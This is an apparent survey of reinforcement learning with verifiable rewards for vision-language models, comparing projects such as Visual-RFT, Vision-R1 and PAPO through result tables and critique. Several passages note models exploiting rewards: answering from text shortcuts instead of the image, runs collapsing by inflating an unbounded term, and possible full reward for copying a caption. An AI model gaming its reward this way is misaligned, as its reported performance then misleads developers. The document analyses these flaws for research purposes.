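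*r* = *r*_IoU + *r*_confidence + *r*_format

The first part of the reward is the average IoU of the predicted boxes. The second is the average of *c*, the model's confidence, for boxes that match an object and 1 − *c* for boxes that don't. Suppose a photograph shows one cat. The model draws a box around it with an IoU of 0.60 and a confidence of 0.9, and another around a cushion with a confidence of 0.3. The IoU part is (0.60 + 0)/2 = 0.30 and the confidence part is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.80. Without the cushion box, they would be 0.60 and 0.90, so the extra box lowers their sum by 0.40.

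This formula has two weaknesses. It averages only over the boxes the model draws, so it doesn't penalise missed objects. If a model can outline one cat with an IoU of 0.9 and another with 0.6, it gets a higher IoU reward by reporting only the first. The confidence part also encourages overconfidence. A box with a 70% chance of matching gets an average reward of 0.58 if the model assigns it a confidence of 0.7, but 0.70 if the model assigns it a confidence of 1. Scores still rose on tests that penalise missed objects, so neither weakness seems to have done much harm in these short runs.

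### Visual-RFT against supervised fine-tuning

Liu, Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on very small training sets. They ran each method for 200 steps on detection and 500 steps on reasoned grounding, where the model must find an object from an indirect description, such as the thing that would keep someone dry in the rain. All scores below are out of 100. Detection scores are mean average precision, which rises when a model finds more objects and ranks correct boxes above false alarms. Grounding scores are average IoU.

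| Model and task | Original model | SFT | Visual-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, classification, 1 image per class | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| 2B, classification, 16 images per class | 56.0 | 64.0 | 85.3 |
| 2B, detection, 4 images per category | 19.6 | 25.2 | 40.6 |
| 2B, detection of categories not in the training set | 9.8 | 13.6 | 31.3 |
| 2B, reasoned grounding, 239 images | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| 7B, detection, 4 images per category | 43.0 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
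| 7B, detection of categories not in the training set | 26.3 | 25.7 | 35.8 |
| 7B, reasoned grounding, 239 images | 40.4 | 39.1 | 43.9 |

(2B and 7B are model sizes in billions of parameters.)

Reinforcement learning did better in every comparison in the table, though by less with the larger model. The classification results suggest that the training made Qwen2-VL reliably name things it could already recognise, which is a simpler explanation than the "true deep understanding of the task" that Liu, Sun and colleagues credit. The classification average covers four datasets of flowers, pets, aircraft and cars. On the cars, training with one photograph per class raised accuracy from 56.8% to 93.8%. One photograph can't teach a model to recognise a car from every angle, so Qwen2-VL must already have been able to recognise most of the cars.

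The car results also exaggerate the advantage over supervised fine-tuning. With 16 photographs per class, SFT scored 41.5% on cars, 15 points below the model's score before fine-tuning, which suggests that something was wrong with the SFT settings. Without the cars, reinforcement learning's lead with 16 photographs per class falls from 21 points to 10, and on aircraft alone it was 3 points.

### Three routes to visual reasoning

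Naming and locating objects takes little reasoning. Mathematics problems with diagrams take more, and researchers disagreed about how to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on them. *MM-Eureka* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2025) took the simplest approach and started directly from an instruction-tuned model. *Vision-R1* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) added a cold start on synthetic reasoning, while *LMM-R1* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained on text problems before images. All three groups trained Qwen2.5-VL models and tested them on MathVista and on MathVerse, another set of visual mathematics problems.

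| | MM-Eureka | Vision-R1 | LMM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7B (also 32B) | 7B (also 32B and 72B) | 3B |
| Preparation | None | SFT on 200,000 synthetic solutions | Reinforcement learning on 40,300 text problems |
| Image problems for reinforcement learning | 15,616 | About 10,000 | 65,000 |
| Length of reinforcement learning | Batches of 128 problems, number not reported | 200 steps | About 315 batches of text, then 510 with images |
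| MathVista | 68.2% → 73.0% | 68.1% → 73.5% | 60.7% → 63.2% |
| MathVerse | 47.9% → 50.3% | 46.7% → 52.4% | 34.6% → 41.6% |

(The scores are for the smallest model in each project. The LMM-R1 batch counts follow from its dataset and batch sizes.)

### Starting directly: MM-Eureka

Meng and colleagues collected mathematics problems with pictures from Chinese textbooks and exams. They kept only fill-in-the-blank questions for training, which makes lucky guesses rare. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned 0.5.

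The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points on average across five established benchmarks. On the project's own test of multiple-choice school questions, it gained about 11. The researchers also fine-tuned the same model on the same problems for ten passes, once on the answers alone and once on worked solutions:

| Training | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
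| None | 58.4% | 45.4% | 56.4% | 54.0% |
| SFT on answers | 56.6% | 50.0% | 63.2% | 61.2% |
| SFT on worked solutions | 59.2% | 46.0% | 62.2% | 61.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 56.2% | 65.2% | 65.0% |

Meng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, because it helped in three subjects outside the training data. But supervised fine-tuning on mathematics also raised the biology score by 7 points. Since mathematics problems don't teach biology, much of the gain in chemistry and biology probably came from something more general, such as learning to give an answer in the expected form. The advantage of reinforcement learning is much clearer in mathematics and physics.

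During training, accuracy rose and then fell almost to zero unless the program discarded groups whose rollouts were all right or all wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model also collapsed suddenly, usually just after a sharp rise in the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old policy's. PPO's clipping doesn't limit this ratio when it rises on a token with a negative advantage, so a single token can dominate an update. Meng and colleagues capped the ratio at 3 and added a small KL penalty in a second stage of training.

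The larger model's score on MathVista's geometry problems fell from 74.0% to 56.7% during the first stage. The second stage, which used about 2,000 geometry problems, raised it to 70.2%. On MathVision, which has harder competition problems, the finished model scored 34.4%, compared with 40.1% for the model it started from.

As in many of the text experiments, the training mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. The number of mathematics problems that the larger model failed in all eight attempts hardly changed.

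### A synthetic cold start: Vision-R1

Huang and colleagues wanted their model to learn from DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought, but R1 accepts only text. They had a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model describe each picture, and R1 reasoned from the description. Plain descriptions often left out information needed to answer the question. For a chart of infant mortality in Kiribati, one description explained the axes but gave no values, and R1 guessed 34.2 for 2019. To prevent this, they had the vision-language model first attempt a solution, then write a description guided by that attempt. The new description gave the value for each year, and R1 correctly answered 40.1.

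The researchers kept the chains of thought that reached the right answer, paired them with the original images, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on them for two passes. The average scores below cover MathVista, MathVerse and a third benchmark, MM-Math:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.7% | 1,285 |
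| Cold start only | 44.5% | 3,566 |
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning with a 16,000-token limit | 47.7% | 3,107 |
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning with a limit of 4,000 tokens, later 8,000 | 55.4% | 2,057 |

The cold start made the model worse at first. The model had learned from R1 to write long answers, but most of its correct answers were among the shorter ones. Under a tight length limit, long attempts failed, so training favoured the short, correct ones. The limit could then be raised without the model becoming long-winded again.

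Huang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone does not easily produce complex reasoning in these models. Their individual scores support this less well than their averages do. On MathVerse, the model trained only by reinforcement learning did as well as the full recipe (52.6% against 52.4%), and most of its deficit in the average came from MM-Math (28.8% against 40.2%). MM-Eureka, which also had no cold start, came within half a point of Vision-R1 on MathVista. A cold start may help with some problems, but it wasn't necessary for most of the gains on the two benchmarks these projects share. Vision-R1's cold start also used 200,000 solutions from a much stronger model, so part of its improvement is distillation.

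Huang and colleagues emphasise that Vision-R1 scored 73.5% on MathVista, only 0.4 points below o1. But on MathVision, o1 scored 60.3%, far ahead of even the larger MM-Eureka model. Vision-R1's training data included MathVision problems, so that test could not measure how close it was to o1.

### Text before images: LMM-R1

Zhang and colleagues suspected that image datasets contain too many easy questions to teach reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on text problems, on image problems, or on one after the other:

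| Training | Average on five image benchmarks | Average on two text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Images only | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 39.4% | 51.1% |
| Text, then images | 41.0% | 51.4% |

A model trained on text alone scored slightly higher on the image benchmarks than one trained on images. Judging by answer lengths, this may be because the text questions required more reasoning. During image training, the average answer shrank from about 150 tokens to fewer than 80, because the model could answer most of the questions with hardly any reasoning. During text training, it grew from about 600 tokens to 800.

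However, text training lowered the score from 28.4% to 25.0% on the version of MathVerse in which the whole question appears inside the picture. Further training on geometry diagrams raised it to 36.7%, whereas the same geometry training without the text stage gave 27.0%. The order therefore seems to matter, at least for this small model. But the two-stage models also trained for longer, and the experiment had no image-only run of the same total length. Image-only training was still slightly better on MathVista and on a test of general visual questions.

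### When written reasoning helps

Few of these projects checked whether the reasoning itself was responsible for the gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, tested this in April with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three tasks. In the easiest, the model decided whether a banner or slogan was positive or negative. The others were to identify 100 types of aircraft and to answer questions about spatial relations. Each model trained for 300 steps, and the researchers tested it both with and without written reasoning:

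| Task | Original, direct / reasoning | SFT, direct / reasoning | Reinforcement learning, direct / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banners | 80.7% / 80.1% | 90.7% / 90.2% | 97.2% / 97.8% |
| Aircraft | 55.5% / 47.6% | 75.9% / 75.8% | 63.6% / 83.3% |
| Spatial relations | 56.9% / 49.8% | 58.2% / 59.6% | 61.0% / 62.2% |

Reinforcement learning scored highest on all three tasks. It beat SFT by about 7 points on banners and aircraft, but by less than 3 on spatial relations, the task that needs the most reasoning.

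Written reasoning lowered the original model's scores on aircraft and spatial questions. After reinforcement learning, it raised scores on all three tasks, by 20 points on aircraft. The model had practised only with written reasoning, so answering directly was unfamiliar, and the large difference doesn't prove that identifying aircraft takes reasoning. A fairer test would compare it with a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer directly.

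Chen, Li and colleagues also added a reward for longer answers:

*r*_length = 1 / (1 + e^−(*L* − 100))

Here *L* is the length of the answer. With this reward, accuracy fell on aircraft and rose on spatial relations, so they conclude that longer thinking improves performance on complicated tasks and harms it on simple ones. But the formula gives 0.007 at a length of 95, 0.5 at 100 and 0.993 at 105. This is practically a bonus for passing 100 tokens, so the experiment tested a minimum length and provides little evidence about much longer reasoning.

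### Video and sound

*Exploring the Effect of Reinforcement Learning on Video Understanding* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is one of the better-controlled comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B with each method on the same 6,000 questions. For each question, the model received 16 frames of someone doing a household task and picked the next action from several options. The correct option was what the person did next, so nobody had to label the answers. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers added correct chains of thought generated by newer Qwen models, one of them with 72 billion parameters.

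| Test | Original | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kitchens as in training | 34.8% | 43.8% | 46.0% |
| New kitchens | 34.0% | 44.1% | 50.2% |
| New places and kinds of task | 31.6% | 38.2% | 44.9% |
| LongVideoBench, a general video test | 32.9% | 40.0% | 43.4% |

The lead was only 2 points on familiar kitchens but 6 or 7 in new settings. Answers didn't get noticeably longer during training, and the reasoning often became less coherent. In one case, the GRPO model made the same wrong argument as the SFT model but still chose the right answer. *GRPO-CARE* (2025), a follow-up with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, modified GRPO to keep the reasoning and answer consistent. It scored 57.0% on familiar kitchens, compared with 52.3% for ordinary GRPO.

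In audio, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2-Audio-7B on multiple-choice questions about everyday sounds. A typical question asks what makes a clickety-clack noise, with a train on tracks and footsteps on a wooden floor among the options. They tested the model on MMAU, a benchmark of speech, music and other sounds from different sources:

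| Training | MMAU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.2% |
| SFT, all parameters | 51.8% |
| SFT, small set of added parameters | 56.4% |
| GRPO with written reasoning | 61.1% |
| GRPO with direct answers | 64.5% |

Humans score 82.2% on this test. Unlike the aircraft study, this experiment compared a GRPO model trained to answer directly with one that reasoned in writing, and the model that answered directly did better. Six months later, *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) reported 78.1% on the same test with a newer model, also trained by GRPO without written reasoning. So at least for recognising sounds, the benefit of reinforcement learning doesn't depend on a chain of thought.

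Some of the gain may not depend on the sound either. *Audio Question Answering with GRPO-Based Fine-Tuning and Calibrated Segment-Level Predictions* (2025) describes a language model that was given only the questions and answer options of another audio test. After GRPO training, it scored higher than models that received the recordings.

### Were the comparisons fair?

The two methods usually had the same questions and answers to learn from, but the same number of training steps can require different amounts of computation. During reinforcement learning in the suitability study, the model wrote eight answers of up to 1,024 tokens for every image and was then trained on all of them. Supervised fine-tuning needs only the name of the aircraft, which is a few tokens long. A developer with few labelled images and plenty of computing time may accept the extra computation, but the results don't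 show that reinforcement learning is more efficient overall.

The audio study offers something closer to a fair comparison. Li and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on all 38,000 questions four times over and reported the best checkpoint. Their published settings indicate that GRPO used at most 8,000 questions, with eight answers to each. GRPO still scored 8 points higher, and a lack of data or training for SFT can't easily explain that gap.

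Poor SFT settings are a bigger concern for the image studies. In Visual-RFT, the model did worse on cars after SFT than before, and MM-Eureka's ten passes over the training data could easily have led to overfitting. Tuning the learning rate and stopping earlier would probably have narrowed SFT's gap with reinforcement fine-tuning in both studies.

Another difference is that supervised fine-tuning on bare labels gives a model no practice at reasoning, while the reinforcement learning runs usually prompted it to reason. Adding worked solutions doesn't fully solve this, because the model being trained didn't write them. In LMM-R1, fine-tuning on reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter model made the 3-billion-parameter model worse, and Vision-R1's cold start also made its model worse.

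A better control would fine-tune the model on its own correct answers, sampled afresh throughout training, using the same amount of computation as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scored about 9 points higher in ReFT's similar comparison on text, but the two methods didn't use equal computation. It is therefore plausible that reinforcement learning has a real advantage on images, but the advantage is probably smaller than the largest gaps reported in 2025.

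## Whether the training teaches a model to look at the image

A vision-language model can get a question about a picture wrong because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly from what it read. Most of the 2025 experiments in visual mathematics scored only the final answer, so their results don't show whether perception or reasoning had improved. Later studies that measured the two separately found that a reward for the final answer can improve reasoning a good deal while leaving perception almost unchanged, because a model can often work out or guess the answer from the text of the question.

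### One reward for reading and reasoning

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, trace where the credit goes. They split a rollout into a part *p* that describes the image and a part *r* that reasons from the description. For a question *q* and an image *I*, the probability of the rollout is

π(*p* | *q*, *I*) × π(*r* | *p*, *q*)

and its contribution to the policy gradient, with reward *R*, is

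*R* × [∇log π(*p* | *q*, *I*) + ∇log π(*r* | *p*, *q*)]

This is a simplification, because a real model still has the image in its input while it reasons, but it shows that the same *R* multiplies both terms. GRPO replaces *R* with the advantage, which is also the same for every token in a response. Training therefore reinforces a misreading of a chart if the model still picks the right option, and discourages a correct reading if the model then makes an arithmetic error.

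Over many rollouts, reading the image correctly should still earn more reward than misreading it, but how much more depends on how often the model can answer correctly without reading the image correctly. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time when it has read the image correctly. If a misreading always leads to a wrong answer, reading correctly adds 0.8 to the average reward. If the model can still get the answer from the text 60% of the time, reading correctly adds only 0.2. If it can do so 80% of the time, reading correctly adds nothing, so the reward does not favor better reading.

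### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with GRPO and sorted 200 of its wrong answers by hand. In 67% of them, the model had misread the picture, for example by attaching the label *x* to the wrong side of a figure. The rest were mistakes in reasoning or calculation, or final answers that contradicted the model's own steps.

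That share of perception errors alone doesn't show that training neglects perception, though one would expect such a share if it did. If a model makes 50 perception errors and 50 reasoning errors, and training halves only the reasoning errors, the share of perception errors rises from 50% to 67%.

A more direct test is to compare a model's errors before and after training. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO and examined its errors on We-Math, a visual mathematics benchmark. Perception errors fell by only 7.6%, while reasoning errors fell much more. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sorted the errors, so the exact figure depends on how it classified them.

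Long reasoning may even make perception worse. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they started from. All eight were less accurate than the originals on five tests of perception. On the researchers' own test, the four 7-billion-parameter models trained only by reinforcement learning scored between 60.3% and 63.3% on perception, while the two that had supervised fine-tuning first scored 55.7% and 59.2%. These models also differed in their training data, which may explain part of the gap.

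Liu, Xu and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token counts when a model computes the next one. The reasoning models gave less weight to image tokens and more to the instructions, and the weight on the image fell further as the reasoning grew longer. Attention weights don't reliably show what a model uses, and in a longer text the weight is divided among more tokens. But the researchers also changed the reasoning length directly, by shifting the model's internal activations towards those typical of long or short reasoning. Accuracy rose with length at first and then fell, and it peaked at longer reasoning on MathVista than on MMHal, which tests whether models invent visual details.

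### Training with the pictures removed

The gray-rectangle experiment mentioned earlier was part of a larger comparison. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same Geometry3K questions in four ways, changing only what came with the question. They then tested every version with the real pictures and with gray ones:

| Shown during training | Gain with real pictures at test | Gain with gray pictures at test |
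|---|---|---|
| The real picture | +23.8 points | +1.9 |
| A caption of the picture | +17.1 | +2.4 |
| Nothing | +13.7 | +1.5 |
| A gray rectangle | +12.5 | +1.4 |

The models trained without pictures improved, but the improvement appeared only when they were tested with pictures. They had probably become better at using the numbers in a diagram after reading them, a skill a model can practise on the text of geometry questions. Learning to format answers doesn't explain the gain, because training without pictures still produced about half of the usual improvement on questions where the original model already gave a readable answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it produced 78%.

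To see which visual skills had changed, Ye and colleagues tested the smaller model on pairs of pictures. The two pictures differ in one fact, so the same question has a different answer for each, and the model must get both right. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer twice and scores zero. When an arrow marked the point to read, accuracy rose by 14.3 points after training with real pictures and by 13.8 after training with gray ones. When the question only named the point, so that the model had to find it, accuracy rose by 1.8 points after training with real pictures and fell by 2.8 after training with gray ones.

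### Questions that need the picture

Ye and colleagues then kept GRPO and its reward the same but changed the questions. One asks for the *x*-coordinate of the point with the smallest *y*-coordinate. In one picture the lowest point is at (−1, −1), and in its twin the same point is at (6, −1), so the model can't get the answer from the text. They made 2,880 such training prompts from 720 scenes with 8 or 12 points each. Some ask for a coordinate and others for the point's label.

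The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new scenes with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training on gray versions of the same scenes gave almost no gain. The image encoder was frozen throughout, so the model received the same image tokens as before and had learned to use them better.

Another version kept the pictures but added a caption that the model could read the answer from. The model earned just as much reward in training, but after 30 steps its score on pictures alone had risen by 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 without the caption. This is the clearest evidence that the shortcut causes the harm, because the pictures, reward and number of steps were the same in both versions.

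A developer can get most of the gain by mixing coordinate plots into ordinary training data. Replacing a third of an ordinary training set with questions about these plots raised accuracy on the 20-point scenes by 27.5 points. Training on plots alone raised it by 33.0 points, and training on ordinary questions alone lowered it by 1.0. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same after the mixed training (51.9%, against 50.9% before) but fell to 41.9% after training only on plots. Each mixture was a single run. The skill carried over to coordinate plots from another source, but scores on tables and on marked values in other kinds of picture changed by at most 5.3 points. Nobody has yet shown that the same approach works for photographs.

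### Answering from one image out of several

Questions with several images offer another shortcut, because a model can answer some of them without using every image. Cho and colleagues audited 32,688 questions from 19 public multi-image benchmarks. Two AI models checked most of the questions, and a person settled their disagreements. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. The researchers removed these and other faulty questions and built the ASTERISM benchmark from the rest.

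They then tested 23 open models with one image visible and the others turned gray, and calculated

ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only)

A ρ of 1 means the other images add nothing. The median ρ was 0.78 on the removed questions and 0.18 on the kept ones, so the audit seems to have worked.

Models take the shortcut even when it gives the wrong answer. On the ASTERISM questions, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers from three models matched an answer the same model gave when it was shown only one of the images. A wrong option picked at random would have matched about half the time.

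A correct answer taken from one image earns the same reward as one that combines several, and reinforcement learning did little to change the habit. Of the 22 public variants of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Cho and colleagues tested, none beat the original by more than 1.6 points. Training on their own set of questions didn't help much either, until they changed how the algorithm shares out the credit:

| Model | No further training | GRPO | DAPO | Cross-image credit assignment |
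|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.7% | 41.7% | 43.0% | 46.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 58.7% | 57.8% | 58.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 66.7% | 65.7% | 70.6% |

Cross-image credit assignment (CICA) computes, for each token,

σ = log π(token | all images) − log π(token | best single image)

where the best single image is the one that makes the token most likely. If a token has a probability of 0.60 with all images and 0.55 with the best one, σ is 0.09, and one image explains the token. If the probability with the best image is only 0.10, σ is 1.79. CICA raises the weight of high-σ tokens in the update and lowers the weight of the others, so the average weight stays at 1. In a correct answer, the tokens that needed several images get more of the credit, and in a wrong one they get more of the blame.

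When Cho and colleagues shuffled the σ values among the tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.3%, slightly worse than with plain GRPO. So the gain came from crediting the right tokens, not merely from weighting tokens unevenly. The entropy-based weights described earlier brought only modest gains on text. The shortcut may be one reason for the difference, because it creates a specific problem with equal credit that CICA can correct.

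### Penalising answers that ignore the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues changed the objective itself. Their method, Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), hides a large part of the image, for instance 60% of its patches, and asks how likely the model's answer would have been without them. Let *u* be the answer's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one. PAPO adds to the GRPO objective a term proportional to

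*u* − log *u* − 1

If masking the image doesn't change the answer's probability, *u* is 1 and the term is 0. If the answer is three times as likely with the full image as with the masked one, the term is 0.90. An answer that ignores the image is therefore at a disadvantage compared with one that depends on it.

The term has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising it by making its text less and less likely when the image is masked. Some runs collapsed in this way, and the researchers added a penalty on the entropy of the outputs to prevent it. The term also measures only dependence on the image, so an answer that follows closely from a misreading of the image scores well.

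PAPO raised the average score by 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points in four of the five comparisons. The gain in the fifth was 8.2 points, but the run without PAPO had collapsed. The "4.4%-17.5%" in the abstract refers to relative improvements. More than half of the 2.9-point gain over GRPO at 7 billion parameters came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Better perception should help with counting, though, and a manual check found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO.

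Miao and colleagues re-tested PAPO and did not find the overall gain. On eight benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter PAPO models averaged 44.7% and 46.2%, while the team's own GRPO and DAPO runs, without PAPO, averaged 45.5% and 47.4%. The team was promoting a rival method, but it had no obvious reason to make plain GRPO look good.

### Finding a planted error

*ViCrit* keeps the training objective unchanged and makes perception the task by having a model find the wrong words in an altered caption. Finding the error counts for 0.9 of the reward and the format for 0.1. Wang, Yang and colleagues also accept an answer that copies extra words from around the error. As they describe the rule, a model could earn full reward by copying the entire caption, though the results on other tests suggest that the model didn't do this.

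The average over eight general benchmarks rose from 50.6% to 53.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 59.8% to 63.2% for the 72-billion-parameter model. The share of the larger model's captions that mentioned an object absent from the picture fell from 26.4% to 21.0%.

The method did not improve every kind of perception. On a test of 607 planted errors, the larger model's overall score barely moved, from 42.4% to 43.0%:

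| Type of planted error | 7B, before → after | 72B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 12.5% → 38.8% | 26.3% → 40.0% |
| Colour | 23.8% → 46.3% | 36.3% → 48.8% |
| Position | 9.9% → 6.2% | 28.4% → 17.3% |
| Text in the picture | 45.6% → 21.5% | 54.4% → 25.3% |

The researchers blame an uneven mix of errors in the training data. If they are right, a model trained this way learns to check the kinds of details that the planted errors usually involve, and can get worse at checking others.

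### Rewarding a useful description

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewards image descriptions that help answer questions about the image. The model writes a description without being given the questions. A language model that isn't given the image then answers multiple-choice questions from the description, and the reward is its share of correct answers. For example, if the description mentions a "red frisbee", the language model can answer a question about the frisbee's colour.

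The questions have to be impossible to answer from general knowledge. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote them, and a smaller one answered each with and without the image. The researchers kept a question only if the smaller model got it right with the image and wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. They also shuffled the options each time, in case the reader was biased toward a particular letter.

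This reward uses a neural network to answer questions, not to grade the description, and a program checks the answers by exact matching. That makes the reward harder to exploit than a judge model's score, but it doesn't penalize a false detail in the description unless the detail affects an answer.

The trained 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as Qwen2.5-VL-72B on a test that, like the training reward, has a language model work from descriptions. That similarity makes the test weaker evidence than a second experiment, in which Xing and colleagues used the model's captions to pretrain new vision-language models. With a million of these captions, one new model scored 6.8 points higher on questions about infographics and 3.6 points higher on questions about charts than it did with a rival set of the same size.

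### Training perception and reasoning together

Miao and colleagues combined a reward for descriptions with ordinary RLVR. In their method, PRCO, one model plays two roles under different prompts. Given the question, the Observer describes the relevant evidence in the picture, and the Solver answers from that description. The Solver gets the usual reward for a correct answer and the right format. The Observer's reward is the share of the Solver's answers that are correct.

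For each question, the Observer writes four descriptions of the image, and the Solver answers eight times from each. A description's reward is the fraction of those answers that are correct, so six correct answers earn it 0.75 and two earn it 0.25. GRPO compares the descriptions only with each other, so a good one gets credit even when some of the answers based on it are wrong. Plain GRPO gives no separate credit for reading the image.

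The Observer could cheat by writing the answer into the description, so a language model checks for this and sets the reward to zero if it finds the answer there. The Solver could ignore the description and look at the picture, so it gets no picture for the first 40 of 200 steps.

| Training | 3B, average of eight benchmarks | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 42.5% |
| GRPO | 38.0% | 45.5% |
| DAPO | 41.2% | 47.4% |
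| PRCO without updates from the Observer | 41.6% | 48.2% |
| PRCO | 42.5% | 49.6% |

On We-Math, PRCO cut the 7-billion-parameter model's perception errors by 39.2%, about five times as much as GRPO did. But training the Observer as well as the Solver raised accuracy by only 1.0 point for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. Perception errors may be easier to remove than the scores suggest, since a model that reads a diagram correctly can still fail at the next step. Lu and colleagues make a similar point about perception rewards in general, and add a stronger model's complete solutions to the rollouts so that the policy also learns to use what it sees.

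### Cropping, searching and writing code

A model doesn't have to rely on its first look. It can crop or rotate the picture with a short program and look again, or search the web for facts that the picture doesn't contain. Visual-ARFT applied RLVR to such actions in 2025, and *Visual-RFT++* (November 2026) brings them together with the naming and locating tasks of *Visual-RFT*. Each kind of action has its own reward, to which a format reward is added:

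- **A final answer** earns its F1 score, which measures how many words it shares with the reference. If the reference is "Golden Gate Bridge" and the model writes "Golden Gate", all of its words are right but one is missing, and F1 is 0.8.
- **A search query** earns its similarity in meaning to a query that a person wrote. A neural network measures the similarity, so this reward is not strictly verifiable.
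- **A program** earns 1, whatever it does.

The training treats each step as a separate sample and rewards only that step, so a search query gets no credit for leading to the right answer later.

Rewarding any program at all sounds careless, but alternatives did no better. These are F1 scores on 200 questions about pictures that the researchers had rotated, darkened, blurred or otherwise damaged:

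| Reward for writing a program | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 |
| Training without a reward for programs | 35.6 |
| 1 for any program | 50.7 |
| 1 for a program that runs | 51.3 |
| Similarity to a reference program | 28.4 |

Nearly all of the model's programs ran anyway, so requiring them to run made little difference. Requiring similarity to a single reference program probably penalised programs that did the job differently. Without a reward for programs, the model improved little, presumably because it had too little reason to try the tool.

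Access to the tools explains only part of the improvement. The untrained model scored 37.8 when prompted to write and run code. On 150 questions that required web searches, it scored 53.5 without a search tool and 55.7 with one. After training on just 20 annotated examples, it scored 63.8. GPT-4o scored 72.1 with the same search tool and without this training.

A model with tools still needs to see the picture well. The trained model chose the right kind of repair for 94.6% of darkened pictures but only 68.2% of upside-down ones. A common cause of failed searches was that the model had misidentified something in the picture at the start. The reward for writing a program can't correct this, because it doesn't depend on whether the crop shows the right part of the picture.

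### Current vision-language models

Cho and colleagues name four general-purpose vision-language models whose developers used RLVR in post-training: ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, Xiaomi's MiMo-VL and GLM-4.1V, which is in the table above.

Earlier reinforcement learning seems to have left the shortcuts in place in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Qwen3.5-9B. When Cho and colleagues tested the two models on ASTERISM, 81% and 75% of their wrong answers, respectively, still repeated an answer from a single image. CICA then raised their scores by 2.6 and 4.9 points, so RLVR could still improve them after the earlier training. *Visual-RFT++* likewise raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on the search questions from 62.3 to 70.4.

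The strongest commercial models also have trouble combining images. Cho and colleagues tested several on 400 human-checked questions that were especially hard for open models. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67.9%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra with 62.8%. The best open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 60.7%.
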